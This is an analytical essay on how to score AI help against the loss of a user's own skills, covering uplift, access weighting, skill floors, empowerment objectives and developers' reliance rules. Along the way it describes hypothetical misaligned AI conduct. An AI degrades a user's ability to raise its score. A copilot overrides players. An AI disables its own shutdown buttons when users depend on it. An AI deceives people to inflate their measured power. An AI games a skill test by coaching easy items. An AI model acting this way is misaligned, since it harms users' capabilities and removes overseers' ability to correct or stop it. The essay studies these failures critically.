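Uplift is useful for making a single decision. A council with a limited number of phones to give away could use it to decide where a phone would add most. AI safety researchers use it to estimate how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker can do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

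Uplift gives an AI the wrong incentive when used as a continuing target, because the AI is rewarded when the person's own ability declines. After a year of delegating, Marta handles as many letters with the AI as before but 15 fewer without it, so her uplift has risen from 30 to 45. Teaching her reduces it to 20. Basu and Foster required a literacy measure to rise when an illiterate person becomes literate and nothing else changes, a condition that Chakravarty and Majumder call *monotonicity*. Uplift instead falls by one each time Marta learns to handle a letter that the AI could already handle for her.

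For the same reason, the AI scores better as Tomas forgets the little he knew about formulas, and worse as Lena learns some algebra. Ruth's uplift is the highest, which correctly reflects how much the descriptions help her. But if she wanted an operation that would let her see, an AI with this target would have a reason to talk her out of it.

Dividing assisted performance by unaided performance, instead of subtracting, does not help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines uplift in harmful capabilities this way. Marta's ratio is 1.6 at the start, about 2.3 after delegating and 1.3 after teaching. When someone can do nothing unaided, the ratio is infinite. That may be acceptable for flagging a novice who suddenly becomes able to make a dangerous virus, but it is useless for Ruth, because an AI that described one picture in a hundred would get the same score as one that described 95.

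The paper also gives a synergy ratio, which divides assisted performance by the person's score alone or the AI's score alone, whichever is better. If the AI could handle 70 letters on its own, this ratio would be 80/70 both before and after Marta's year of delegating. Her decline would no longer raise the AI's score, but it would not lower it either.

Subtracting erosion from uplift has the same limitation. After Marta delegates, the result is 45 − 15 = 30, the same as the uplift she started with. Her unaided ability cancels out, leaving her assisted ability minus the 50 letters she could have handled if she had never had the AI. Her decline lowers the score only if each letter of erosion subtracts more than one point. At two points per letter, delegating scores 15 and teaching scores 50.

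### Counting only unaided ability

An AI can raise this score for Marta only if she becomes better at handling letters herself, not by doing more of the work. For Lena, the score is close to what her school wants to know, as long as the AI compares her with the 60 she would otherwise have reached and not only with her earlier self.

The rule is plainly wrong for Ruth. Her score stays at zero however good the descriptions become, so an AI following the rule would have no reason to describe anything to her. It would press Tomas to take lessons he does not want. If Marta had two days left to object to a wrong bill, the AI would gain nothing by drafting the objection and might gain something by making her struggle to write it herself.

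### Counting assisted ability in full

Nussbaum's theory supports counting the ability in full, since she sets her threshold in terms of *combined* capability. If Ruth can find out what is in a picture whenever she wants to, she has that capability, and the description is one of the conditions that make it possible. Similarly, we count a short-sighted man as able to read even if he needs glasses. London and Heidari quote the World Health Organization's statement that assistive technology maintains or improves a person's "functioning and independence", so using an aid need not count against independence.

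Counting assisted ability in full also directs help to the people who need it. Suppose an AI has time either to teach a skilled trader, who could then handle 80 letters alone instead of 70, or to help someone who cannot read the official language handle 60. If only unaided ability counts, the AI should teach the trader. If assisted ability counts in full, it should help the other person, which fits Nussbaum's view that those who need more help should get more. That person's tax bill is just as correct when the AI supplies the help.

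Tomas is also better served. He can do everything he wants with his spreadsheets, and no school or government had reason to insist that he learn formulas. Nussbaum's example of an unimportant ability is whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, and a child who never learns to do this has not been stunted. Writing formulas is more useful, but it is hardly central to a dignified life.

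An economic model gives Tomas's choice some further support. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI can leave a worker worse off. In *steady-state loss*, the worker eventually produces less than before adopting AI, but may still have chosen well, because large early gains can outweigh a small later loss. In the *augmentation trap*, the worker's whole working life goes worse, by the worker's own standards, than it would have without AI. Caosun and Aral prove that workers who set their own usage never fall into the trap, since they could have chosen not to use AI at all. But workers in the model foresee exactly how much skill they will lose. Real users often overestimate what they can do alone, so their choices are weaker evidence that they are better off.

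Lena's case is the most serious objection to full counting. Her assisted score stays at 90, so nothing seems to have gone wrong. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes the same problem in the workplace. A memo that a junior analyst writes with a lot of AI help is indistinguishable from one a colleague writes unaided. Only the unaided work builds the judgment a senior analyst needs, but it looks like wasted time if only the memos are counted.

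Marta's own score is also too high after she has delegated for a year, because assisted ability alone doesn't measure how secure her capability is. She still handles 80 letters with the AI, but if the company closes her account, she will handle 35 instead of 50.

### Partial credit

Partial credit is a compromise that uses the fraction α from Basu and Foster's literacy measure. This method counts the AI's help but reduces the credit for it when Marta's skill declines.

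The result depends heavily on α. In household data from rural India, Chakravarty and Majumder found that the states' literacy ranking changed with α. Whoever chooses α can likewise determine whether an AI should teach or delegate. Suppose delegating had raised Marta's assisted ability to 90, while her unaided ability still fell to 35. Teaching would score higher with α at ½, by 75 to 62.5, but delegating would score higher with α at 0.9, by 84.5 to 83.

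Literacy researchers can estimate α from what people who live with a reader manage to do. It is less clear what α should estimate when the help comes from an AI, because Marta's assisted score already leaves out the letters the AI cannot help her with. Any further discount has to reflect something else, such as the risk of losing access or the value of being able to do things oneself. Without such a reason, the discount is unfair to Ruth, whose score at α = ½ could never exceed 50 even if the AI described every picture perfectly.

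Partial credit can also make a government complacent. *Benchmarking the Effective Literacy Rate* notes that Basu and Foster's measure is almost always higher than the ordinary literacy rate. A ministry that counted AI help and published only the higher figure might conclude that it could cut evening classes.

### Weighting by the chance of access

This rule uses the same formula as partial credit, with *p* in place of α, but *p* has a definite meaning. If official letters arrive at random times, the weighted score is the number out of 100 that Marta can expect to handle.

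This weighting shows how much people with nothing to fall back on stand to lose. When *p* drops from 0.95 to 0.7, Ruth's initial score falls by 22.5 and Marta's by only 7.5. The loss always equals the fall in *p* multiplied by uplift. Uplift therefore measures exposure as well as benefit. When Marta's uplift rises from 30 to 45, she has 50% more to lose if the AI becomes unavailable.

The weighting protects unaided ability much less when the supply is reliable. Each letter Marta can no longer handle alone lowers her score by 1 − *p*. Losing 15 letters therefore lowers it by 4.5 points at *p* = 0.7, but by 0.75 at *p* = 0.95 and 0.15 at *p* = 0.99. At *p* = 0.95, an AI would improve its score by making her unable to handle those 15 alone if this let her handle one more letter with its help.

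Weighting scores by access to AI can count a tool as beneficial even if it lowers unaided performance. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reports that in the Turkish school experiment, the plain chatbot raised pupils' normalised practice scores by 0.137 and lowered their scores in the later unaided exam by 0.054. If *p* is the share of problems for which pupils have the chatbot, and we treat the two scores as comparable, which is only roughly right, the weighted effect is 0.137*p* − 0.054(1 − *p*). This is positive whenever *p* is above about 0.28. The plain chatbot would therefore count as good for pupils' mathematics if they could expect to have it for at least three problems in ten. The tutoring version would score higher, but both would count as good.

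People reasonably let skills go when a tool is dependable. Few of us, for example, practise long division in case calculators fail. But there are several reasons to think that 0.75 points understates what Marta has lost.

First, *p* is an average. A value of 0.95 fits an AI that is down for 72 minutes every day, but also one that is down for 18 days in a row once a year. Marta can wait 72 minutes, but 18 days could use up most of the month she has to object. The value of *p* also depends on the period it covers. If the company has a 5% chance of closing for good each year, it has only about a 60% chance of still running after ten years.

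Relearning also takes time. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy their more successful peers. An expert's unaided work is worth 1, and experts start using AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than that. Once everyone has lost their skill, however, the value of AI-assisted work must fall below 0.32, under the model's standard settings, before people go back to working alone. This is because anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and looks unsuccessful until it returns. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49. This model is also theoretical, but it accounts for something the weighted score omits, the poor work Marta would do for months after losing access.

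The weighting also treats unaided ability as useful only when the AI is unavailable. But Marta also uses her knowledge while the AI is working, to notice that a refund is not a sale. In Caosun and Aral's model, part of what AI adds can depend on the user's own judgment. If so, a user whose judgment declines will eventually get less from the AI too. Caosun and Aral also allow for workers who value a skill because it lets them understand things independently, a benefit an employer has no reason to count.

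### Who should set *p*

The AI company is a poor choice because a high *p* makes its product look valuable and makes any skill its customers lose look unimportant. The company also has considerable control over the true value. Lambiotte finds that a temporary period of low prices can leave people relying on AI after prices return to their earlier level. A company could report excellent reliability while Marta's skills declined, then charge more than she can afford. She would lose access even though the service had never failed. The AI is also a poor choice, since it may not have information about the company's plans.

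Marta's own confidence is not enough either. Nussbaum says that the security of a capability is objective, and that a government has not achieved it if it "bewitches people into believing they are secure". She wants us to ask how far each capability is protected from the whims of the market and from power politics. A regulator or consumer body could estimate this from outage records, notice periods, past price rises and earlier withdrawals. Outage records alone would miss a lot. For example, they would have given no warning of the export controls that stopped Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Such events are rare, so the estimate would be rough, and publishing Marta's score at both 0.95 and 0.7 would be more honest than choosing one.

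The estimate should also use the user's time horizon rather than the supplier's. Caosun and Aral compare a manager who expects to stay three years with a worker planning a ten-year career. In their illustrative figures, the manager has the worker use AI for 26% of the work, while the worker would choose 14%. As a result, the worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential instead of 86%. Their example is about employers, but an AI company that judged its product by this quarter's sales would have an even shorter horizon than the manager.

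Even with an outside estimate of *p*, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Tomas can decide that for his own spreadsheets, but the public should debate whether a country's adults should be able to read without a particular company's help.

### Two figures and a floor

An AI could report the two abilities side by side instead of combining them. Marta would score 50 unaided and 80 assisted at the start, 35 and 80 after delegating, and 65 and 85 after teaching. An average then couldn't hide the decline in her unaided ability after delegating. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes what happens to organisations that keep no separate record of skill. Their managers see only positive figures, and the damage goes unnoticed because "the account in which it would appear does not exist".

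The unaided figure has to come from work done without AI, because results achieved with AI can overstate what people can do alone, as they did with the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. An AI that estimated Marta's skill from the letters it wrote with her would probably overestimate it.

Separate figures for performance with and without AI also help readers avoid assuming that all AI help does damage. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI finished a game with about 27 of 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for people without it. In later rounds without AI, the people who had used it had no reliable advantage. *The generative paradox* (2026) points out that unchanged unaided performance is not in itself evidence of deterioration. These players got help and learned little from it, which is acceptable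 unless the purpose was to learn.

Reporting two figures doesn't settle what an AI should do when one rises and the other falls. Setting a floor for what the person can do without help answers part of this question. If the floor for official letters is 40, the AI has failed Marta when her unassisted figure drops to 35, however many letters she can handle with its help.

Nussbaum's theory supports a floor as well as full counting. Some of the central capabilities on her list depend on internal ones, such as literacy and basic mathematics, and more of another capability does not make up for losing them. She compares stopping people from using a developed ability to imprisonment, but thinks that bad conditions can "cut deeper" by stunting the ability itself. Education is also often *fertile*, her term for something that opens up many other options. If Marta loses her grasp of the official language,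 she may find it harder to follow a court hearing or talk to her child's teacher, and counting tax letters would not capture either difficulty.

*The generative paradox* gives a collective reason too. It warns that many separate decisions to delegate, each sensible in itself, can leave too few people able to supervise AI-supported work, recover from failures or teach their successors. Each trader in Marta's town might reasonably stop reading official letters, as long as someone else could still tell when the AI had misread one.

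The floor has to differ between people and skills. Lena's school might set hers at 55 problems, so she would fall short at 45. The school could also require her to practise, since Nussbaum defends compulsory education as necessary preparation for adult capability. Tomas needs no floor for spreadsheet formulas, though he might need one for the arithmetic that lets him notice when a quotation is ten times too high. For Ruth, a floor on seeing pictures would be absurd. A sensible test would remove only the AI being assessed and leave her everything else she uses, such as braille labels and the help of a sighted friend. The floor would then apply to how well she could manage if one company withdrew its product.

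For adults, a floor can easily become paternalistic. Nussbaum wants governments to give adults opportunities, not to make them function in particular ways, and an AI that refused to draft Marta's objection until she had done her reading practice could make her lose the case. It would do better to write the letter, explain it to her, and tell her when her unaided results are slipping. Liu and colleagues worry that developers optimise current systems only for short-term helpfulness, and this approach would at least take longer-term effects into account. If Marta understands the risk and still prefers to delegate, the decision is hers. But the AI should not be the only judge of whether she understands it, because it gets credit for every extra letter she delegates.

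A floor also doesn't prevent losses above it. Marta could go from reading 50 letters to reading 41 without crossing a floor of 40, so the AI would still have to report the decline. If the AI chose the test letters, it could coach her on 40 easy ones and leave her unable to read the rest. Someone else should therefore choose the letters, preferably from those the tax office has recently sent, and mark her answers.

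## How proposed AI objectives and developers' rules treat the AI's own help

Some researchers have built assistants that aim to give a person more control without guessing what the person wants. How they measured control determined whether the assistant's own help counted toward that control. Companies that sell assistants have instead written rules about when their models may encourage reliance.

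### Empowerment on a small grid

Most of these assistants use a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. In machine learning, *empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. It is the *channel capacity* between the two, a term from communication theory for the most information that an input can carry to an output. Here the input is a sequence of actions, *A*, and the output is the state the agent ends up in, *S′*:

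empowerment = max over *p*(*A*) of [ H(*S′*) − H(*S′* | *A*) ]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of one bit. The expression in brackets is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is taken across all probability distributions *p*(*A*) over the available actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it will do.

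A person stands on a three-by-three grid and has one move. She can step in any of four directions or stay put, and walking into a wall leaves her where she is. From the centre she can end up on any of five squares, so her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. From a corner she can end up on any of three, which gives 1.58 bits. If heavy blocks fill both squares next to her corner, she can only stay put, and her empowerment is zero. A robot that drags one block away raises it to one bit.

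In a world without chance, as here, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of end states. The subtraction matters when chance plays a part. If the floor is so slippery that she slides to a random one of the five squares whatever she does, she may still end up in five places, but her empowerment is 2.32 − 2.32 = 0. In the original version, the agent must also be able to perceive the difference it makes, so *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) measures how much an agent's actions can affect what its sensors later register.

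This calculation treats a robot that helps her as part of her surroundings. If the robot moves a block whenever she points at one, pointing becomes a way to move blocks, and her empowerment rises. So unless a designer excludes the robot, empowerment counts assisted ability in full.

### Moving blocks and steadying a lander

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants by adding a multiple of the human's empowerment to the ordinary reward, which covered things like avoiding collisions. They first tried this in a grid where a simulated person was hemmed in by four blocks that only a robot could move. The robot was not given the person's destination. Comparison robots tried to infer it from the person's movements.

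| Robot | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every square | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Inferring the person's goal worked best when the robot had a short, correct list of possible goals. When the list was long or wrong, the robot sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The person then stood next to the block, which gave the robot no further information about the goal.

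Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot that could override their commands. Calculating true empowerment takes too long during a game, so the copilot used a substitute. It simulated random continuations from the current moment and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the empowerment bonus. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode players who wanted to land and hovered instead, because hovering keeps the lander under control.

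Once the robot has moved a block, the person can walk through the gap even if the robot breaks down. The copilot, by contrast, steadies the lander only while it is helping to fly, and Du and colleagues did not report how well people landed on their own afterwards. The bonus could not have revealed any loss of skill, because it measured control over the lander without separating the player's share from the copilot's.

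*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) changed the measure to make it work in more complicated settings. Its version, *effective empowerment*, is the information that the person's current action carries about later states, given how the person and the assistant actually behave, added up over time with later moments counting for less. It no longer takes the maximum over everything the person could do, but it again includes the assistant's help. In one kitchen of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the new assistant scored 91.3, against 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random and 5.1 for Du and colleagues' method. The "human" was a program trained to imitate human players, and Myers and colleagues list the lack of real people as a limitation of their experiments.

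Effective empowerment doesn't count options that a person never takes. If a trader always contests a wrong bill, or always pays it, her action never varies, so it carries no information about what follows and the situation adds nothing to her score. Sen's fasting person would likewise get no credit for being able to eat. The 2005 definition does count unused options, which brings it closer to the capability approach. Myers and colleagues do prove that, over a long enough period, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward the person achieves. But they assume that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world and that she chooses with some randomness.

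Myers and colleagues also warn that maximising empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, for example, but few people would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

### Long-term human power

Neither version of empowerment mentions goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from them instead. Their AI considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates, for each goal *g*, the probability *V*(*g*) that she would reach it if she tried. Her power is

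*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²

The exponent is adjustable and was set to 2 in the experiment, which favours reliable options. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. The AI then combines the power of everyone affected, giving most weight to those with the least power, and adds up the results over time.

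Heitzig and Potham calculate *V* under the AI's actual behaviour, so its help counts in full too. Suppose Marta has two goals: paying a bill, which she can always do, and getting a letter properly answered. With the AI, she has an 80% chance of getting the letter answered, so her power is log₂(1² + 0.8²), or 0.71 bits. If a year of delegating cuts her unaided chance from 50% to 35%, her power without the AI falls from 0.32 to 0.17 bits, but the AI's score for her stays at 0.71. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI would teach people useful skills, but the objective gives it a reason to do so only when the skill also raises what a person can achieve with the AI's help.

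When the AI in this design predicts what people will do, it assumes they expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out, so it can increase their power by making binding promises. For example, it can label two buttons and commit itself to do what the labels say. Such a commitment limits the AI's discretion to withdraw its help, as Pettit asks of anyone with power over others, but it does not bind the company that runs the AI. Help that the AI is likely to give unasked still counts towards people's power without any commitment, much as the potentate's helicopters would.

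Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from the rest of the space. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. Like the moved block, the open door would have remained useful without the robot.

They also worked out on paper when the AI would let someone switch it off. In their model, a person can achieve more with the AI than without it, and the AI can disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. It usually leaves only the pause button working. But if the person could achieve almost nothing without it, about a hundredth of what she can achieve with its help in their example, it disables both. Heavy dependence therefore gives this AI a reason to resist being switched off. The model treats what the person can do alone as fixed, but in practice an assistant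 that let its user's skills lapse would move her towards the point where it would no longer let her pause it. Marta is a long way from that point, but Ruth, who cannot see pictures at all without her AI, is close to it for that one purpose.

To reduce dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that, with some small probability, it will start acting at random or even working against human power. They have not tested this. The assumption resembles weighting by the chance of access, which protected unaided ability very little when the supply was reliable, but it could protect that ability much more because the breakdown is permanent. Their experiment discounted the future by 1% per step. If the AI also assumed a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, about half of the discounted future would come after a breakdown, so what people could do without its help would matter a great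 deal. With a 0.1% chance, the share would be about 9%.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from explicit axioms and name Sen's capability approach as their inspiration. Their calculation still includes the AI's own behaviour. One axiom, neutrality, requires that power depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Under this axiom, being able to read counts for no more than being able to whistle while standing on one's head, which Nussbaum would reject. Heitzig and Potham accept this because they doubt that an AI could reliably work with a list of capabilities like Nussbaum's, and because agreeing on such a list is difficult.

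A designer could still use the set of goals to make unaided ability count. A goal can specify how a result comes about, so the set could include "answer the letter without the AI" as well as "get the letter answered". An AI that wrote every letter would then raise the probability of only the second. But the designer would have to decide how many such goals to include, and for which skills. That is the same decision as choosing how much credit to give the AI's help, and it is harder for outsiders to notice in a list of thousands of goals than in a single fraction such as α.

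### When an empowerment objective disempowers

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant could maximise someone's empowerment and still leave her unable to do anything she wants. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and the assistant can connect her controls in two ways. One lets her reach whichever goal she has. The other blocks all four goals and gives her seven switches that do nothing useful.

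With the panel, she has eight options at each of three moves (flip any one switch or do nothing), which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. The useful controls give her only 13, or 3.70 bits. The assistant that maximises empowerment therefore gives her the panel. According to the preprint, the AI model Claude drafted the text and carried out the derivations, but readers can check this example by hand.

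A measure based on goals avoids the mistake, since the panel makes every *V*(*g*) zero, but by this measure people can have more power because the AI has misled them. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper includes a case in which two people each do better on the whole if both cooperate, but each would be tempted to exploit a cooperative partner. The AI can get the best total by making each believe, wrongly, that the other will not cooperate. Both then cooperate to avoid the worst outcome, and each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. With true beliefs, one would succeed for certain and the other only a third of the time.

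Helping the user may also disempower someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an assistant that raises one person's effective empowerment while a bystander is present. In its illustration, the bystander's actions lead to a variety of futures without the assistant, but all lead to the same future when the assistant is helping the user. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint on this problem that found the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments. These are simple simulations, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a town. It could happen, for example, if an assistant filed an objection for every subscriber and the tax office then took months to reach the letter of a trader who wrote her own.

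### Reliance a person would endorse

Developers' rules start from the user's wishes and don't require measuring power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can supply it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, gained a section in October 2025 that discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. That section is more relevant to someone who treats a chatbot as her closest friend than to someone who needs help with a tax notice.

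Unlike the counting rules, the endorsement test takes into account what each person wants the help for. A rule that subtracts a point for each lost skill treats Tomas's spreadsheet formulas and Marta's official vocabulary alike. Under the endorsement test, Tomas's AI can go on writing his formulas because he never wanted to write them himself. If Marta hopes to read her own letters one day, her AI should explain more and write less. Ruth needs no exemption, because she would obviously endorse having her pictures described. The test also wouldn't allow an AI to raise people's power by deceiving them, since hardly anyone would endorse that on learning of it.

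A person may also approve of some parts of her reliance on AI and object to others. Marta might be content never to read official letters herself but still object to depending on a company that can close her account without notice. An assistant that asked only whether she was happy with its help would miss her objection.

### When dependence has shaped the judgement

The test depends on what Marta would think after careful reflection. Claude cannot observe that, so it has to infer it from what she says, which may rest on a mistake. If she believes she could still manage half of her letters alone when she could manage only a third, she is endorsing less reliance than she actually has. The experiments in which researchers took tools away suggest that such mistakes are common. A fairly simple remedy is to tell her the result of an unaided test before asking whether she endorses her reliance.

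A judgement is harder to deal with when the dependence itself has changed it. Suppose Marta wanted to learn the official language when she first got the assistant, but five years later she says that reading such letters was never worth the trouble. She may have learned something about her priorities. She may also have lowered her hopes to fit what she can now do, as Pettit's prisoner does when he comes to like prison. The test gives the same answer in both cases because she sincerely endorses her reliance in both.

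We can't solve this by always preferring her earlier view. People are entitled to change their minds, and Marta knew less about running a shop at 30 than she does at 35. It is better to ask whether she would accept how she changed her mind. If she tried evening classes for a term and found them dull, she probably would. If she stopped reading notices because the assistant always produced a finished letter before she had looked at them, she might not, once someone pointed this out. An assistant could also ask her at the start what she wants to keep doing herself, save the answer, and show it to her a year later. If her answer has changed, she can at least reflect on the difference.

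Some people may have handed the reflection over to AI as well. Reko, whose assistant plans his days and suggests his replies, might ask it whether he relies on it too much. An honest reply could help him, but if he accepts whatever it tells him, his endorsement is only the assistant's opinion of itself. He would do better to ask a friend, or he could spend a week without the assistant and then decide. During that week he would also learn things he couldn't learn from a conversation, such as whether he misses making his own plans.

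The test also works badly when reliance grows in small steps. Marta can reasonably endorse getting help with each letter as it arrives without ever considering whether she wants to lose the ability to read them. An assistant that applies the test only within one conversation would approve every step. To apply it to the overall change, the assistant needs a record of how her reliance has grown, and she has to be willing to let a company keep that record.

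### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic studied some of these problems in about 1.5 million conversations on its own product, Claude.ai. It classified the conversations automatically so that researchers did not have to read them. A conversation has *disempowerment potential* if it risks leading the user to believe something false about the world, to make value judgements that are not really her own, or to act against her values. The researchers separately looked for signs of *actualised* disempowerment, meaning that one of these things had happened.

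Severe potential for disempowerment was rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rate varied widely by subject and was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, though that figure presumably includes milder cases. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations and carried minimal risk. Actualised disempowerment was less common but followed a similar pattern. Both rates rose with what the researchers call *amplifying factors*, such as a user's emotional attachment to the assistant or dependence on it. Dependence need not be the cause of this correlation, since lonely or distressed people may both depend more on a chatbot and be easier to mislead.

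The low figure for software covers only the harms that the study defines. The software engineers who learned less about a programming library when an AI helped them would not count, because they were not deceived and did nothing against their values. A conversation in which Marta asks for a finished letter would also look harmless, even if it were her two-hundredth in a row and she could no longer have written any of the letter herself. A classifier that reads single conversations will also miss most actualised harm, because people who send a message their assistant wrote and regret it a week later seldom come back to say so.

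Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. This is a problem for any developer that trains models on such ratings, and it shows how much approval at the time can differ from what people endorse on reflection. A person who is told she is right about her husband may be grateful that evening and think differently after talking to her sister.

Anthropic has an interest in the results because it sells the product, and it also chose the definitions and holds the data. The unflattering finding about ratings suggests that the researchers were not only looking for good news, and they have published prompts from the study so that others can examine their definitions. But outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the same conversations, and the figures do not show whether people who use other companies' assistants fare better or worse.
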